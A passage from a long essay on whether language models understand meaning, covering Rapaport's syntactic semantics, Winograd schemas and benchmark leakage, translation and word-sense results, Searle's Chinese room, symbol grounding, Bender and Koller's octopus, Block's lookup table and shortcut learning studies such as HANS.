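Their examples don't show that reference is unnecessary. Aphid-sized accordions don't exist, but aphids and accordions do, and a critic could say that the whole network of related words has meaning only because some of them refer directly to things. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others, and agree that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut". They also accept that the most human-like understanding may require acting in surroundings like ours. But they deny that meaning is acquired all at once. People meant something by "water" before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and chemistry later added to that meaning. If they are right, a machine could understand a good deal long before it understood as much as a person, so "until" is a misleading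 word for describing when machines understand meaning.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, defended a related view, which he calls syntactic semantics, well before GPT-3. In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (Rapaport, 2007), he treats semantics as relations between two sets, such as words and things, and syntax as relations within a single set. His first thesis is that a system can turn semantics into syntax. A computer can't contain the things that words refer to, but it can contain representatives of those things and relations linking words to them. The words and representatives then form a single set, which the computer can work on by manipulating symbols. The second thesis is that people are in the same position, since they have direct access only to their own internal representatives of the world.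 The third is that people understand one system in terms of another that they already understand, and that this chain has to end in a system they understand through its own internal relations.

The usual objection is that such a system is circular, like a dictionary that defines words only with more words. Rapaport answers that a brain is closed in the same way, because everything it receives from outside becomes neuron firings related to other neuron firings, yet people still understand the world. This is a good answer to the claim that no closed system could understand. It helps less with a model trained only on text, which begins with W and has to work out T′ from what people have written. Even Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had a sense of touch, which such a model lacks. This difference between models and people has narrowed because many of the most powerful models now also process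 images and sound.

In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025), Rapaport takes the successes of language models to suggest that many features of intelligence are embedded in the texts people have recorded, but he finds it "not at all clear" that the models understand natural language. His theory allows a machine to reach understanding by manipulating symbols but leaves open whether any particular machine has done so.

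### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that was supposed to settle such questions. It used pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after an example by Terry Winograd. The best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

What is too large is the trophy, and what is too small is the suitcase, so changing one word changes what "it" stands for. Readers work this out from what they know about sizes and containers, much as they do with the box in the pen.

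*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules for writing a pair of test sentences. The two sentences must differ by only a word or two and read so naturally that people hardly notice the ambiguity. The answer mustn't follow from what a word can apply to. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy because pills can't be pregnant. The answer also mustn't follow from which words often occur together, which rules out asking whether a racecar or a school bus was going "fast". The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences in a pair, so on average it is right half the time, while people are right about 95 per cent of the time.

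At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 per cent on a preliminary set of pronoun problems, mostly taken from books and newspapers. Language models then improved very fast. On a standard set of 273 Winograd sentences, one system reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and another reached 90.1 per cent that November. The builders of both had given their models extra training on similar problems. In 2020 GPT-3 got nearly 90 per cent, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*

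In 2011, Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that the Winograd Schema Challenge would attract ultra-clever brute-force techniques that solved it without any understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably find a way to do this. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he and his colleagues built the system that scored 72.5 per cent.

Some critics complained that a program could get some of the answers from word statistics. In one sentence, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs far more often than trees, so a program could choose the roof from that association alone. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 sentences of this kind among the 273. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would score only about 57 per cent, so simple associations cannot account for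 a score of 90 per cent.

Subtler statistical patterns might explain more of the models' high scores. Yanai Elazar and colleagues blamed lenient scoring, remaining flaws in the sentences, and leakage of knowledge and reasoning from the huge training texts. When they corrected for these, scores fell significantly. Quanta Magazine describes a similar result on WinoGrande, a collection of 44,000 sentences written by online workers and filtered to remove easy ones. The best models had reached almost 90 per cent, against 94 for people, but they did much worse when they had to get both sentences of a pair right. Scoring by pairs is fairer because a model that always picks the sports car over the mail truck gets half the single sentences right but none of the pairs. *WinoWhat* (2025) recounts that small changes of wording, such as a different tense or a synonym, also made the models of 2020 less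 accurate.

Leaked questions still affect other tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of leakage for 13.8 per cent of 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Six models scored an average of seven percentage points lower when questions referred to their subject less directly, and almost 20 points lower in law and ethics. A seven-point drop is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but it is only a small part of a high score.

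Kocijan and his colleagues, who include two creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge, concluded that Winograd schemas were easy for people and easy to mark but had failed as a test of common sense. They thought it was a mistake to assume machines must resolve pronouns the way people do.

That conclusion also creates a problem for step 1. Either a machine can work out what "it" means without common sense, in which case this part of understanding language needs less knowledge of the world than almost everyone had supposed, or it needs common sense and the models have some. A sceptic can reply that resolving pronouns is a very small part of understanding, which is true, and that the models' knowledge of containers may be useless for any other purpose. Kocijan and his colleagues made the second point about specially trained models, and they noted that Elazar's analysis did not cover models like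 GPT-3. They suggested harder tests, such as carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do this routinely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that act, observe what happened and continue until they finish a task, without a person guiding each step.

### Choosing senses and translating

Even people find Bar-Hillel's sentence hard if they don't know the story. In *Human Translateability Test*, Ellis (1959) read it and the sentence about the inkstand to four Britons and four Americans. One asked whether "pen" meant a writing pen or a pig-pen, another wondered about "penitentiary", and another thought it was a joke.

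Translation programs were still unreliable in 2024, even when given the story. When the translator Michael Farrell asked for an Italian version, GPT-4 used *penna*, the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL used *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen. In *You, human*, Farrell (2024) did not think that the two services had learned about sizes, and pointed out that Little John might live on a farm. Still, the result is awkward for step 2, because two programs built only to translate did better than a far more general one. The test used only one sentence, and it is famous, so its translation may have been in the training text.

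Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested many more words in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. They gave models a word in its context and a list of dictionary senses to choose from. In one passage, an old church stands "amid the fields", and "field" has 17 senses. GPT-5.5 chose correctly for 95.6 per cent of 4,861 words. Systems built specially for the task scored about 80 to 85 per cent, and always choosing a word's most common sense scored 62 per cent. A list of senses makes the task easier than ordinary reading, so these figures are an upper limit for ordinary reading.

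The test words and an earlier set of answers had been public for years, so GPT-5.5 may have seen them in training. But lexicographers who reviewed 363 doubtful cases for this study changed 211 of the old answers, and GPT-5.5's choices scored only 91.8 per cent against the old set. A model repeating leaked answers would have repeated their mistakes. The study used runs of GPT-5.5 to pick out the doubtful cases, which may have favoured it, although leading models from other companies also gained about three points from the corrections. However, *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a recent overview by Roberto Navigli that found persistent failures on rare senses, and the playpen sense of "pen" is probably rarer now than it was in 1960.

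The newest translation results go well beyond the major languages. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) tested leading models in November 2026 and used two language models as judges to compare their output with human translations. Each cell of the table gives the first judge's score out of 100, followed by the second's.

| System | English and 31 other languages | English and 64 languages with less text | Mandarin and 5 minority languages or varieties |
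|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95 / 92 | 94 / 88 | 92 / 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95 / 93 | 95 / 91 | 91 / 70 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95 / 92 | 94 / 89 | 87 / 70 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89 / 88 | 79 / 78 | 56 / 51 |

The three general models do almost as well on the 64 languages with less text as on the larger ones, but Microsoft's translation service falls behind. The last column, which includes Tibetan and Uyghur, is much less certain because the judges differ by about 20 points on the best models. The first judge may also favor DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is one of the two models whose scores it averages. That model came first overall by the first judge's scores but only fourth by the other's.

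People are not very reliable judges of translation either. In the Hunyuan team's check, ten annotators each scored 651 translations out of 100, and experts then revised their scores and averaged them. When the team compared pairs of translations of the same text, an annotator's scores favoured the same translation as the experts' averages only 55 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60 per cent for the automatic judge. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) likewise found low agreement among both people and models. Scores like those in the table can show that a system is good, but they can't rank systems a point or two apart.

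Tencent's largest translation model came close to the general models. The first judge gave it an overall score of 88.5, against 92.1 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the second gave it 81.9 against 83.0. Tencent designed it to translate and to follow instructions about translating, and it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Translation this good evidently doesn't require all of a general model's abilities, which counts against step 2, although the smaller model may still have plenty of knowledge about the world.

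Human translations are no longer a safe upper limit on quality. *REBEAL* (2026) argues that the human reference translations are no longer the best available, and that automatic scores don't reflect this. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used another automatic judge to rank the entries at WMT, the field's main translation competition. Translations people wrote from scratch ranked 13.3 on average, in the middle of the table. Machine translations corrected by people, the arrangement Bar-Hillel had recommended, came first with an average of 1.3. The judge may simply give better ranks to wording that stays close to the original, as corrected machine translations do, and its makers say that only human judgments could settle this.

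Machine translators still make many errors on ordinary material. In 5,000 samples of real use, 56 per cent of translations by Tencent's previous model had at least one accuracy error, and the new model reduced the share with mistranslations by 43 per cent. Even so, for widely used languages, machines at least come close to Bar-Hillel's own standard, the average qualified translator. They reached that level without anyone writing his universal encyclopedia by hand.

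### What people mean but do not say

Good translation doesn't guarantee a grasp of irony, hints or what a speaker assumes the listener knows. The evidence on these skills is older, and Keller and Eisenmann's July 2026 review relies mainly on tests of GPT-4, which is several generations behind current models. In one large 2024 study, GPT-4 matched people at working out what someone falsely believes and beat them on irony and other non-literal speech. Those tests had been in print for years, so the model may have been trained on them. When other researchers wrote new tests, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

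A small change to a familiar story could also cause errors in the models of that period. In the original story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test, but in many such variants it still answered that the character believed the bag contained chocolate. It seemed to have learned how the story usually goes, but in 2025 another group traced many of the errors that models made on Ullman's stories to a more ordinary failure to infer that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. When the researchers stated such facts in the story, many of the errors disappeared.

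## The case that general ability would still not be understanding

Tests of reading and translation measure only functional understanding. Some critics think these tests are inadequate, because a machine could pass them all, and do every human job, without its words meaning anything to it. Others think language models lack understanding because they have no contact with the world, which is different from lacking general intelligence. If either group is right, AGI would not necessarily understand meaning.

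### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it badly burned, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but readers know he didn't, and a program with stored facts about restaurants could give the same answer. Enthusiasts said the program literally understood the story.

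John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, rejected this claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined doing the program's work himself, locked in a room and knowing no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the symbols he returns answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and someone outside would see no difference in quality between them and his answers to questions about English stories. But he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

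Searle argued that the computer lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. He agreed that understanding comes in degrees, since he read English better than French and French better than German. But he held that the computer understands nothing at all, like his car and his adding machine.

Searle heard what is known as the systems reply from people at Berkeley. They told him that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not know that the story was about a hamburger.

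Searle's answer is less decisive than it looks. Suppose somebody memorizes a chess program in which numbers stand for the pieces and squares. He could beat a grandmaster by exchanging numbers with her and never find out that he was playing chess. The chess would still be excellent, so a person can carry out a process that has an ability he lacks. Searle thought understanding was different, because the part of him that handled English knew that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handled Chinese knew only that one squiggle follows another. But the two sides disagree about whether following the right rules could amount to knowing what a symbol refers to, so his answer is open to the charge he made against his opponents, that they begged the question.

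*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room can't be just a list of answers, because a Chinese speaker can ask the room to multiply any two numbers. Ten-digit numbers alone can be paired in about 81 billion billion ways. The rulebook must therefore contain a method of multiplication, and the man who follows it will really be multiplying. This corrects the impression that the room works like a large phrase book. It doesn't refute Searle, who allowed the room any program and would have said that having a method isn't enough for understanding, since an adding machine has one too.

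Another reply is to put the computer inside a robot, so that cameras and arms connect its symbols to things. According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle held that the sensors would supply "just more Chinese". The man would receive extra symbols without knowing that they came from a camera, and hand back symbols without knowing that some of them moved an arm. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes the computer inside the robot as still a Chinese room.

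If Searle is right, a program could do everything people can do and still understand nothing, so AGI defined by performance would not be enough. He thought brains were machines, and that another machine could also understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that he was attacking the view that mental states depend only on their causal roles, regardless of whether neurons or transistors fill those roles. He would therefore replace "until AGI exists" with something like "until someone duplicates what brains do physically".

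Searle's Chinese room argument does not support the claim that narrow programs will fail at language, because the room's answers are always correct, and it would fully meet the needs of an engineer who wanted a translator. Someone who starts with Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen, then turns to the Chinese room when the translations prove good, has switched from functional understanding to intrinsic meaning.

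Masi (2025), in *No Consciousness?*, argues that meaning requires conscious experience, and links meaning to AGI again by redefining general intelligence to include genuine comprehension. By that definition, no machine can understand before AGI exists, but a machine that did every human job without being conscious would not count as AGI.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's worry into a problem that engineers might solve. He asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

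*Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) explains why a learner cannot get every meaning from a dictionary. To understand a definition, she has to understand the words in it. When she looks those up, she finds more words she doesn't know. Because every dictionary is finite, she eventually returns to words she has already looked up, without having learned anything. She must therefore learn the meanings of at least some words in another way, probably through her senses.

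A learner may need to be shown what only a few words refer to before she can learn the rest from definitions. Suppose a dictionary defines "foal" as a young horse, "horse" as the animal that a foal grows into, and "stable" as a building for horses. A learner who knows all the other words in these definitions but none of these three can't learn them from the dictionary alone. Once someone shows her a horse, she can work out "foal" and "stable" without seeing either. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats the dictionary as a network of words linked by their definitions and examines how large a starting vocabulary a learner would need to reach all the rest.

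Harnad also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarizes. The system first forms copies of what its senses register, then reduces them to the features that mark out a category, such as those that distinguish horses from cows. These representations ground a basic set of symbols, which the system combines to build the remaining meanings. This offers an answer to the "just more Chinese" objection, because an image of a horse keeps something of the horse's shape, while the word "horse" is an arbitrary label. Searle could still insist that a man copying out the numbers that encode the image would not know what it showed.

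Grounding of this sort has little to do with generality. A machine that sorts tomatoes by camera connects its label "ripe" to ripe tomatoes, although it can't do anything else. A model trained only on text could discuss tomatoes in forty languages and still lack that connection. If understanding requires grounding, AGI is the wrong condition to set, because a very general system might lack grounding and a narrow one might have it. The sorting machine doesn't match human understanding either, because it has grounding but almost none of the knowledge that lets a cook hear "these tomatoes won't last" and start making sauce.

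### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the grounding problem to language models. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across:

M ⊆ E × I.

The relation M is a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is an intent that it can convey. Understanding means working out i from e. The words' conventional meaning helps but often isn't enough. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that he wants a hand inside the coat. A model trained only on text gets the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn M from any amount of text.

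In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus lives near two islands where two castaways, A and B, send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do with similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself, much as ELIZA's users did. Finally, when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

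This story contains a claim about what meaning is and a prediction that a system trained on form alone will fail a sensitive enough test. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also interprets it as a claim that harder questions would necessarily expose the octopus. Bender and Koller gave A's plea for help with the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots would give A sensible advice about her sticks or tell her not to fight the bear.

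That doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because the claim covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Bender and Koller explicitly excluded systems that also learn from photographs, interaction, or examples that people have labelled with the right answer, and current chatbots have usually had training of that kind. Even so, the prediction has done badly. Much of a chatbot's information about bears and sticks probably comes from the text it learned to predict, and the later training can hardly have covered every emergency.

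Bender and Koller gave an example that is harder to explain away, a model trained only on Java programs. The training data contains the code but not what happens when a computer runs it, so they argued that the model couldn't learn to execute a program. Colleagues objected that published code often includes tests that state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get some of Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its designers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. Ordinary writing is full of similar material. A novel may give a character's words, what she wanted and what the others did in response. All of this is still form, so a strict defender of the argument can say that the meanings themselves are still missing, but the text contains a great deal of evidence about them.

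They also admitted that their thesis could be challenged by some translation systems that learned from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched translations. If these systems became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, they would seem to have learned meaning from form. They noted that the alternative is that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That explanation would protect their thesis but weaken Bar-Hillel's, because his best evidence that language requires broad knowledge was that translation requires it.

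Researchers disagree about how much of the world's structure text preserves. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) retells the story with a "statistician octopus" and argues that patterns in text carry implicit grounding, because models trained on text arrange concepts much as models of images and sounds do. This similarity is good evidence that text contains information about the world. It may not settle which word refers to which thing, just as a map without place names could fit more than one island, although a more detailed map would fit fewer.

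Models that act have more evidence about meaning than the octopus. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete" and "file". The feedback still reaches the model mostly as text, and it changes the model permanently only if developers use it in later training. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting changes how a model represents meanings. They also cite a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

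### Whether meaning can be borrowed

People talk about Napoleon without having met him and about electrons without having seen one. They can do so because they belong to a community whose use of those words goes back to someone who had contact with Napoleon or with evidence of electrons. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes how Mandelkern and Linzen extended this idea to language models in 2024. A model learns from words that have a history of use, and its own words may refer to the same things. Koch developed the idea further in 2025, arguing that a name in a model's output can belong to the same chain of use as the name in its training text.

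Even a very simple program can inherit reference from the people whose words it uses. When ELIZA replied "Tell me about boats", the word "boats" came from a person who meant boats, so on this view it presumably still referred to them. If inherited reference were enough for understanding, ELIZA would have understood the word in 1966, and few people would accept that.

Rhee therefore wants more than a chain of use. People judge whether someone refers to Paris by what that person can do with the word, such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepting corrections and returning to the topic later. Rhee thinks a language model can acquire a numerical version of this pattern from human writing, and calls the result derivative reference. He denies that models refer as people do, because they lack perception, memories of events and responsibility for what they say. His account fits the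 intermediate cases better than an all-or-nothing test does. It makes the amount of borrowed meaning depend partly on ability, but not on general ability, since a program could handle place names well and do little else.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have these. Ambiguous words make the first premise attractive. If a friend says "The pen is broken", whether she means a biro or a playpen depends on what she had in mind. They deny that a model can do without such intentions by borrowing meaning from other people's usage, or by relying on relations between concepts. Yet they agree that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output, so on their view an output can be reliable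 and useful but strictly meaningless.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take the opposite side. They start from the fact that language models compute with vectors instead of the arbitrary symbols Harnad had in mind. They separate five things that people call grounding and argue that reference is the one at issue. In the version published in 2026, they set two conditions for it. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected for carrying that information. Tree rings meet only the first condition, since they carry information about a tree's age but nothing selected them for that. If people reward a model for correct answers about which cities are in France, and training strengthens an internal state that tracks this, that state would seem to meet both conditions.

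If they are right, a model trained only on text can have states with intrinsic meaning, while one that also processes images may lack them, so cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for intrinsic meaning. They don't claim that a model with such states understands anything, and they think the states are probably not enough for understanding.

Masi objects that the people giving the feedback do all the grounding, so the problem has moved from the machine to them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that models circumvent the grounding problem by using text that is already meaningful to people, and that they can only subtract from that meaning by making things up. But children also learn most of their words from people who already know them, and nobody says that a child's word "whale" belongs to her teacher. Masi allows that a model may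 no longer depend directly on human input after training. It matters more whether training leaves the right sort of connection behind, and philosophers remain split on that. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

### What reading leaves out

In *AI and the limits of language*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, accept that language models have some genuine understanding but call it shallow. They blame this on language itself. A sentence conveys very little, they say, and people understand it because they already know a great deal that isn't in words. Their example is again the box in the pen. Much of what people know takes other forms, such as images, maps and practised movements. A musical score leaves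 out much of what a recording contains, and neither provides the skill to play the piece. They compare a language model to a student who has picked up the jargon of a subject without knowing what he is talking about. They conclude that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if training continued until the heat death of the universe.

Some of their evidence is out of date. Writing soon after a Google engineer declared the chatbot LaMDA a person, they said that such systems could remember only about a paragraph and could explain long division but not do it. Later models can take in whole books and do long division, so these failures evidently came from the systems of the time and not from the limits of language.

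The gap between describing an activity and doing it is a more lasting difficulty. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) imagines someone who has learned about an activity entirely through language and then acquires a body, and asks whether she would learn anything new by trying it. She surely would, such as how to keep her balance on a surfboard. But plenty of people who have never surfed understand a story about surfing. Browning and LeCun could answer that those people have been wet, cold and off balance, and that this experience helps them understand the story. That is plausible, but it makes their claim harder to test, because no adult has learned about the world from text alone.

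Browning and LeCun think deep understanding doesn't require intelligence as broad as a human's. They point out that crows, octopuses and apes are intelligent without human language. They also think neural networks are very good at picking up information that language leaves out. A robot that had learned how cups tip and spill might know something about cups that a fluent chatbot didn't, though the robot couldn't explain it. Their argument gives no reason to doubt that a system trained on video and practice as well as text could reach deeper understanding.

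### Conversation as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that AGI is mathematically impossible, and conversation is one of their main examples. Rapaport (2023) sets out their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. A machine as intelligent as a person would need software that emulates the human mind and brain. To write it, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no such model is possible, because the brain is a complex system and complex systems cannot be modelled in this way.

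Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. Averages over time or over many cases lose essential information about a complex system, and what it does next depends on more than the last step or two. Conversation fits this description well. A remark at dinner may make sense only to someone who remembers a quarrel ten years earlier, and nobody could work out its meaning by studying other families' dinners. Landgrebe and Smith infer that a machine could not learn to converse properly from any body of data. Approximation won't help, they say, because the errors will grow exponentially. An error of 0.1 per cent that doubled with every turn would exceed 100 per cent after ten turns.

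Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that nobody currently knows how to model such systems, not that it can't be done. Mathematicians can prove that some tasks are impossible for any computer. The best-known example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of that kind. They repeatedly refer to "existing" or "known" mathematics and rely on eminent physicists who doubted that a sufficiently radical advance would come. Rapaport remarks that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus.

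Rapaport's second reply is more important here, because it would hold even if perfect models were impossible. People don't have perfect models either. They misunderstand puns, give the wrong answer in emergencies and crash cars, yet they manage by ignoring most of what goes on around them. A machine only has to perform within the human range. It needn't copy the brain to do so, just as two sorting programs can put a list in the same order by different steps. He also asks why a machine would have to predict a conversation to take part in one.

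That question shows the weakness in the argument about growing errors. Errors accumulate when someone makes a long forecast and can't revise it. In conversation, each reply gives the listener a chance to notice a misunderstanding, and people often ask what someone meant. A driver can't predict every movement of the steering wheel on the way to work, but she gets there by correcting course as she goes. Weizenbaum's "acceptable tolerances" describe this kind of success better than mathematical prediction does.

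Rapaport shows only that nobody has ruled out the possibility that partial models will be good enough. In 2023 he thought ChatGPT had no real ability to remember, reason, revise its beliefs, make plans or keep track of what its user believed. He added that nobody had shown any of these abilities to be beyond computation.

Landgrebe and Smith call mastery of language "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for AGI". If that is true, a computer will match human understanding exactly when AGI exists, and if they are also right about complex systems, neither will ever happen. They would accept the original argument's conclusion but object that "until" wrongly suggests AGI will someday exist. A single machine that conversed as well as people do would refute their position. They maintained that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any given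 conversation as a whole. By July 2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably gave such replies, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. Landgrebe and Smith would surely agree with his denial, but it doesn't support their claim about the data, which was only about what a machine could say.

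## Whether the successes of language software are tricks

People who accept that a chatbot's replies are apt but deny that it understands them often say that it uses tricks. Researchers can test this claim if "trick" is clearly defined. A reasonable definition is that a system uses a trick when it gets right answers through a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in familiar cases but doesn't make it right. Such a system should fail in cases where the feature doesn't accompany the right answer.

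The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that people watching Hans relaxed slightly when he reached the right number, and that he stopped tapping when they did. Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight.

ELIZA fails this sort of test when a user claims to be a river, and thesaurus search fails it on the example of the lorry driver whose spirits sank. Language models are harder to judge because nobody wrote their rules, so nobody knows in advance which shortcuts to look for. A few wrong answers aren't enough to show that a model relies on a shortcut, since people also make mistakes about things they understand. The errors should cluster where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The man in Searle's room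 would pass the test, because it concerns only functional understanding.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would also pass. Suppose a judge can question it by typing for an hour. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour, so Block imagined programmers with unlimited time listing them all and keeping those in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its replies are as good as the programmers could make them, but it only looks them up, and Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster.

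Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the sceptical view of language models treats them as real approximations to Block's machine.

The usual reply is that nobody could build it. Suppose each of the judge's remarks is ten words long, with only ten sensible choices for each word. That makes 10¹⁰ possible remarks. After eight of them the number of possible conversations is

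(10¹⁰)⁸ = 10⁸⁰,

which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and most of the hour is still to come.

Block knew that the machine was physically impossible, but he thought this didn't matter. He was arguing against people who define intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour, and a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute a definition. Critics of language models, however, are talking about machines that exist. A model with a trillion (10¹²) adjustable numbers can't hold a table with 10⁸⁰ entries, so it must produce most of its replies by some far more compact method. That method could still be a collection of shortcuts, as ELIZA's was. But shortcuts, unlike a complete table, will produce wrong answers at some point within the hour, and people can look for these errors.

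### Shortcuts in earlier models

Researchers found some of the clearest shortcuts in programs that determine whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", such a program should label "There are animals outdoors" as following from it, "The pets are sitting on a couch" as contradicting it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neither. The main collection of examples contained more than half a million sentence pairs. Researchers made it by showing paid workers photo captions and asking them to write one sentence of each kind for each caption.

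In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this collection but hid the first sentence of every pair, which should have made it impossible to tell whether the second followed from it. The classifier was still right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a program that always gave the most common label.

The workers' habits had revealed the answers. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping. To write a sentence that had to be true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "outdoors". To write one whose truth was uncertain, they added a detail, such as someone being tall or sad. Gururangan and colleagues then removed the test questions that their classifier had answered correctly. The best of three leading programs scored about 86 per cent on the full test and about 73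 per cent on the remaining questions. It had evidently relied on the workers' habits for some of its answers, but not all.

In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a test to expose a shortcut. They suspected that programs judged one sentence to imply another whenever the first contained all the words of the second. This usually gives the right answer, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply that the doctor paid the actor. The researchers used templates to generate 30,000 pairs of sentences for which the shortcut, or a narrower version of it, always led to the answer yes. That answer was correct for only half of the pairs. They called the test HANS, after the horse Clever Hans.

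One of the four programs tested was BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with extra training on this task. It had scored 84 per cent on an ordinary test. On HANS, it was almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, all four programs did worse than random guessing, and on most kinds of sentence they were right less than 10 per cent of the time.

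This happened because using the shortcut about shared words caused few errors in training. Of about 390,000 training pairs, 2,158 fitted the shortcut and only 261 went against it. When the researchers added pairs like those in HANS to the training examples, BERT learned to answer them correctly.

These results are good evidence that a high score can come from a trick, but weaker evidence that only a general intelligence could do better. BERT stopped making the mistake after training on better examples, without becoming more general. A sceptic could answer that BERT had learned another shortcut that works on HANS. More tests can make that less likely, but examining how a model gets its answers also helps.

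### What happens inside language models

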